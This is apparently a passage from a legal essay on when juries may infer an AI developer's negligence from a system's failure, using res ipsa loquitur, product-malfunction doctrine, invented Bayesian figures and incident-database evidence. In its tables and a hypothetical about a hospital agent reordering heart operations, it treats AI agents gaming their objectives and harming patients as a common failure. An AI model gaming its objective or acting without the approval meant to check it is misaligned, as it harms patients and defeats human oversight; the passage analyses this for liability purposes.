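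Few jurors know how often a careful developer's agent puts operations in a dangerous order, though they know enough about barrels to judge why one might fall. According to *Res Ipsa Loquitor*, a New York State Unified Court System commentary on jury instructions, an expert in a medical case may help jurors "bridge the gap" between their own knowledge and a doctor's. A machine-learning expert could do the same in an AI case if she knew how often such errors occur despite a developer's care.

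Courts are still wary of extending the rule. In 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law, refused to extend it in a lawsuit over airline employees' uniforms. In *When the Thing Does Not Speak*, a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Dennis (2026) approved of the decision and described the rule as a narrow exception to the usual requirements of proof.

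### Robot ipsa loquitur

In December 2017, a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, began to change lanes in San Francisco, then moved back and hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had entered the gap. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently.

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, uses this lawsuit to argue that a plaintiff does not need to find a faulty line of code. A driverless car's cameras, radar and laser sensors record the moments before a crash, and investigators can usually tell from the recording who made the mistake. Between 2014 and September 2018, California recorded at least 120 crashes involving autonomous vehicles, 86 in autonomous mode. Casey reports that investigators assigned blame every time and blamed the car in only two of the 86. If the recording shows no human error, he would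 let the jury infer that the manufacturer was at fault, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

This works well on the road, where people know from traffic rules and long experience what a competent driver would have done. But Casey thinks it would work for all emerging robots, and he defines robots broadly enough to include software. The hospital agent's log would show that the agent moved the patient down the list, and a cardiologist could explain why that was wrong. A log would help much less with a tool that recommends treatments, because doctors may not know even afterwards whether another treatment would have worked better.

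The argument also has a gap that affects cars. A recording can show that the car drove badly, but the plaintiff has to prove that the people who built it were careless. Showing that a human drove badly is almost the same as showing that the driver was careless, but even a careful company's car will sometimes make a mistake that would be negligent in a human. Casey passes over this partly because the test he quotes for res ipsa loquitur comes from the Restatement's rules on defective products, which do not require the jury to infer carelessness. He also acknowledges that, when he wrote, nobody had formally used res ipsa loquitur to assign fault for an automated vehicle's crash.

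His warning about comparisons with human drivers is sound. After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the local police chief said that no human could have reacted in time, but the car's laser sensors could detect her in the dark. A court should therefore compare a developer's system with what other careful developers could have built.

### Inferring a defect instead of carelessness

The test Casey quotes belongs to the malfunction doctrine, a rule of product liability. Under section 3 of the Third Restatement on products liability, a jury may infer a defect if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and did not result solely from other causes. The plaintiff does not have to identify the defect.

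In *Myrlak v. Port Authority* (1999), a man sued the maker of a chair that had collapsed under him, and his expert could not identify which part had failed. According to PastPaperHero's *Myrlak v. Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J*, a study guide to the case, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that res ipsa loquitur generally does not apply to such claims and adopted section 3 instead. Under section 3, a jury can infer a defect without deciding that anyone was negligent.

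The doctrine helps plaintiffs most when a product does something that no version of it should do. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim over a Toyota Camry's sudden acceleration to proceed, although the plaintiff's experts had not identified a software fault that caused it. In 2009 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected a similar claim about a surgical robot that had displayed error messages during a prostate operation, because the patient had no expert to connect his injuries to a defect. Neither case involved a system that had learned its behaviour from data.

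It is harder to call an error by such a system a malfunction. If a developer says its tumour detector will miss 1 per cent of tumours, and it does, the detector is working as described, even for the patients whose tumours it misses. A driverless taxi that accelerates into a wall is easier to call a malfunction, as with the Camry.

A court must also accept that the system is a product. The *Garcia* ruling on Character.AI, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) discuss, makes it easier to bring a malfunction claim against a chatbot, but the judge did not have to decide whether such a claim would succeed. In *Walters*, the judge would not treat OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes as proof of negligence, but that was a defamation case. In April 2026, Abungu wrote that courts would soon have to determine how to treat injuries caused by autonomous agents.

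Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a much broader rule. When an opaque, advanced AI system makes important decisions about individuals, courts would presume that it malfunctioned unless the developer or vendor proved otherwise. They apply this rule mainly to discrimination claims. Like the EU's presumptions, it would push companies to explain their systems. But it would apply to careful and careless developers alike, so a jury could not treat the presumption as evidence that a developer was careless.

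### Why foreseeability is not enough

To infer carelessness from a failure, a jury needs to know how much likelier the failure is without care than with it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why. Let q be the share of developers who are careless, a the chance that a careless developer's system fails in a certain way, and b the chance that a careful developer's system does. After a failure, the probability that the developer was careless is

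P(careless | failure) = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b].

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 medical app developers are careless, and that 30 per cent of the careless ones release an app that fails badly for an untested subgroup, compared with 3 per cent of the careful ones. Then 60 careless developers and 24 careful ones release such an app, so the chance that a developer whose app fails in this way was careless is 60 in 84, or 71 per cent.

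The table gives the same calculation for three failures. All the figures are invented, including the 20 per cent share of careless developers used in every row.

| Failure | Chance without care | Chance with care | Developer was careless | Carelessness caused the failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untested subgroup | 30% | 3% | 71% | 64% |
| Unvalidated setting, such as a new hospital | 40% | 15% | 40% | 25% |
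| Specification gaming | 90% | 70% | 24% | 5% |

Specification gaming is the most foreseeable of the three, since it happens to most developers whatever they do. For the same reason, it is the weakest evidence of whether a developer was careful. If it happened to every developer, the probability that a developer was careless would be 20 per cent both before and after a failure.

The last column is lower because some careless developers would have had the same failure anyway. Of the 60 careless developers whose apps failed a subgroup, 6 would have failed even with proper care, so carelessness caused 54 of the 84 failures. The test in Section 17 is whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen "as a result of" negligence. The last column is therefore the relevant one, and only the subgroup failure exceeds 50 per cent in it.

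Kaye noticed that courts use the phrase "balance of the probabilities" for two different comparisons. Sometimes they compare the chance of an accident when someone is negligent to the chance when no one is. More often they compare the chance that this defendant was negligent to the chance that he was not. Some courts seem to assume, mistakenly, that if negligence makes an accident more likely, the defendant was probably negligent. In the table, carelessness makes all three failures more likely, but in two of them the developer was probably careful.

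### How the results move

The results depend heavily on the share of developers who are careless to begin with. The next table varies that share while keeping the failure rates the same, and gives the probability that a developer whose system failed was careless.

| Failure | 10% careless | 20% careless | 50% careless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untested subgroup | 53% | 71% | 91% |
| Unvalidated setting | 23% | 40% | 73% |
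| Specification gaming | 13% | 24% | 56% |

If half of all developers are careless, any failure that carelessness makes more likely probably came from a careless developer. If only 20 per cent are careless, that conclusion holds only when the failure is more than four times as likely with a careless developer as with a careful one. A lawyer who describes the AI industry as reckless therefore supports this inference as well as gaining the jury's sympathy for her client.

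The figures for careful developers matter just as much. If careful developers released apps with a bad subgroup gap 10 per cent of the time instead of 3, the 71 per cent in the first row would fall to 43. The rate could easily be that high for small gaps, which take thousands of cases to detect. If better methods reduced careful developers' failure rate in new settings from 15 to 5 per cent, the 40 per cent in the second row would rise to 67.

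Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, describes how courts, after some early resistance, came to infer negligence when a commercial airliner crashed, even if it disappeared without a trace. They have been less willing to infer it when small private planes crash. A plausible explanation is that careful airlines' planes almost stopped crashing, so the remaining crashes became harder to blame on bad luck. Similarly, as AI developers get better at preventing a certain failure, a jury will have more reason to blame the next developer whose system fails that way.

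The subgroup figures describe apps with a serious gap in accuracy. A patient who knows only that the app missed her own melanoma has much weaker evidence of negligence, because careful developers' apps miss some too. Suppose that one developer in five is careless and that each developer has the same number of patients. If careless developers' apps miss 2 per cent of melanomas and careful developers' apps miss 1 per cent, her missed melanoma raises the chance that the developer was careless only from 20 to 33 per cent. She needs to show that the app fails many people like her, which outside researchers can sometimes establish without the developer's help.

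### Carelessness in the decision to deploy

The low figure for specification gaming is based only on care in training and testing. But if an agent has a 70 per cent chance of gaming its objective even after careful training, a careful developer should hesitate to let it rearrange heart operations on its own.

Suppose that careful developers make a nurse approve every such change, which stops nine out of ten harmful ones, and that careless developers do not. Of the 1,000 developers, 180 careless ones would still have agents that harm a patient, but only 56 careful ones would. If an agent harms a patient, the probability that its developer was careless rises from 24 to 76 per cent. A failure that careful training could not have prevented can therefore be good evidence that the developer was careless about where and how it released the system.

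This depends on the approval step working. If tired nurses stop only two out of ten harmful changes, the figure falls to 29 per cent. The plaintiff also has to propose a limit on how the agent works, because courts seldom accept the argument that nobody should have released it. But she may hardly need the inference, because the hospital's staff can tell the jury whether anyone had to approve the change.

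### What incident databases leave out

Nobody has measured these rates for real AI developers, but collections of AI incidents are an obvious place to look for them. Hoffmann studied the AI Incident Database. She first identified six ways in which AI leads to harm, using more than 200 incidents that her colleagues at CSET had already classified. Those incidents were not a random sample, so she then tested her categories on a random sample of 200.

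She linked 89 of the 200 incidents to what she calls AI failure, meaning the system made an error, malfunctioned, got worse over time or produced biased output. This was by far the most common category, although an incident could belong to more than one. She infers that, if people used these systems as instructed, either existing safety practices were not good enough or developers and deployers did not apply them properly.

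A court deciding a negligence case has to determine which of those two possibilities is true. A developer was probably careless if it did not apply the best available practices, but if it applied them and they were not good enough, it probably was not careless unless it should have known not to release the system. Hoffmann does not say how often each was true, and she could not have determined this from her sources.

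She treats intent as a spectrum that runs from harm nobody could have foreseen, through negligence and reckless disregard, to harm that someone obviously intended. Placing a borderline incident on it requires knowing how the developers and deployers made their decisions, which outsiders generally do not know. She therefore counted such incidents as unintentional unless she had evidence to the contrary, so her 89 failures may include a good deal of negligence and even some recklessness.

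A database of incidents also omits the systems that did not fail. Eighty-nine failures could come from 100 developers or from 10,000, which would mean very different failure rates. To estimate a and b, a researcher would have to follow careful and careless developers after release and count the failures in each group.

If someone could find out which developers in a random sample of failures had been careless, she could estimate the share of failures caused by careless developers without knowing a, b or q. But journalists do not report a random sample. Suppose careless developers cause 40 out of 100 failures, and journalists report half of those but only a tenth of the other 60. A database of the reported failures would then contain 20 by careless developers and 6 by careful ones, and careless developers would seem to cause 77 per cent of failures instead of 40.

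Some failures are so extreme that a jury would not need statistics to infer negligence. Hoffmann describes voice-recognition software that the testing organisation ETS used to catch people who had someone else take their English test. Over three years it flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still confirmed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. It is very hard to believe that anyone was checking the totals. The people who lost their visas would have trouble suing for negligence, because they were not physically injured. But ETS's failure to notice looks a lot like the case of the barrel that fell from the warehouse, where the accident itself was evidence of negligence.

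### Test records as direct proof

The developer's test records could replace much of this guesswork. In the earlier example of a failure in an unvalidated setting, the failure alone gave a 40 per cent chance that the developer was careless. Suppose that nine in ten careful developers can produce a dated record of a test at a similar hospital, but only one in ten careless developers can. The probability that this developer was careless falls to 7 per cent if it produces such a record and rises to 86 per cent if it cannot. These figures are also invented, but a document that careful firms usually have and careless firms usually lack is informative whatever the exact figures.

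A jury can also read the developer's records instead of drawing a statistical inference from the fact that they exist. If the developer tested the detector on 20 patients from one hospital, the jury can decide whether that was enough. If the records show that engineers found the problem and released the system anyway, the jury doesn't have to infer negligence from the failure itself.

Twerski argues that when a defendant has hard evidence and the plaintiff has only a generalisation about accidents of that type, "the generalization should lose". In his example, a plane crashes during a storm severe enough to cause sudden changes in the wind, and the judge should think hard before letting a jury infer that the pilot or the airline was careless. Similarly, a developer that ran a thorough subgroup test and found no gap has a good answer to the inference that it was careless, even if the app later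 fails some group.

The plaintiff first has to get the records. In the United States she can demand them in discovery, but a judge may dismiss her claim before then if the complaint does not make negligence plausible. Inferring negligence from the failure itself may be most useful in AI cases at this stage, because showing a large gap between groups gives the judge a good reason to let her see what the developer tested.

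A lawsuit can uncover errors that the people running a system have missed. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Many lost hours even though their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it made wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of recipients. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

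Developers might respond by keeping fewer records. Kaye suggests in a footnote that even if careful airlines' planes crashed often, a court might allow an inference of negligence to encourage airlines to install recorders that could survive a crash. A court could allow the same inference against a developer that kept no test results. This would sometimes make a careful developer pay damages because it had lost its files. But keeping them costs very little, and without this rule a developer could improve its chances in court by testing less.

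The heart patient's family should ask for the test results of the version that was running when he died, along with any complaints from other hospitals. They should also ask who approved that version's release, because that person can testify about what the developer knew at the time.
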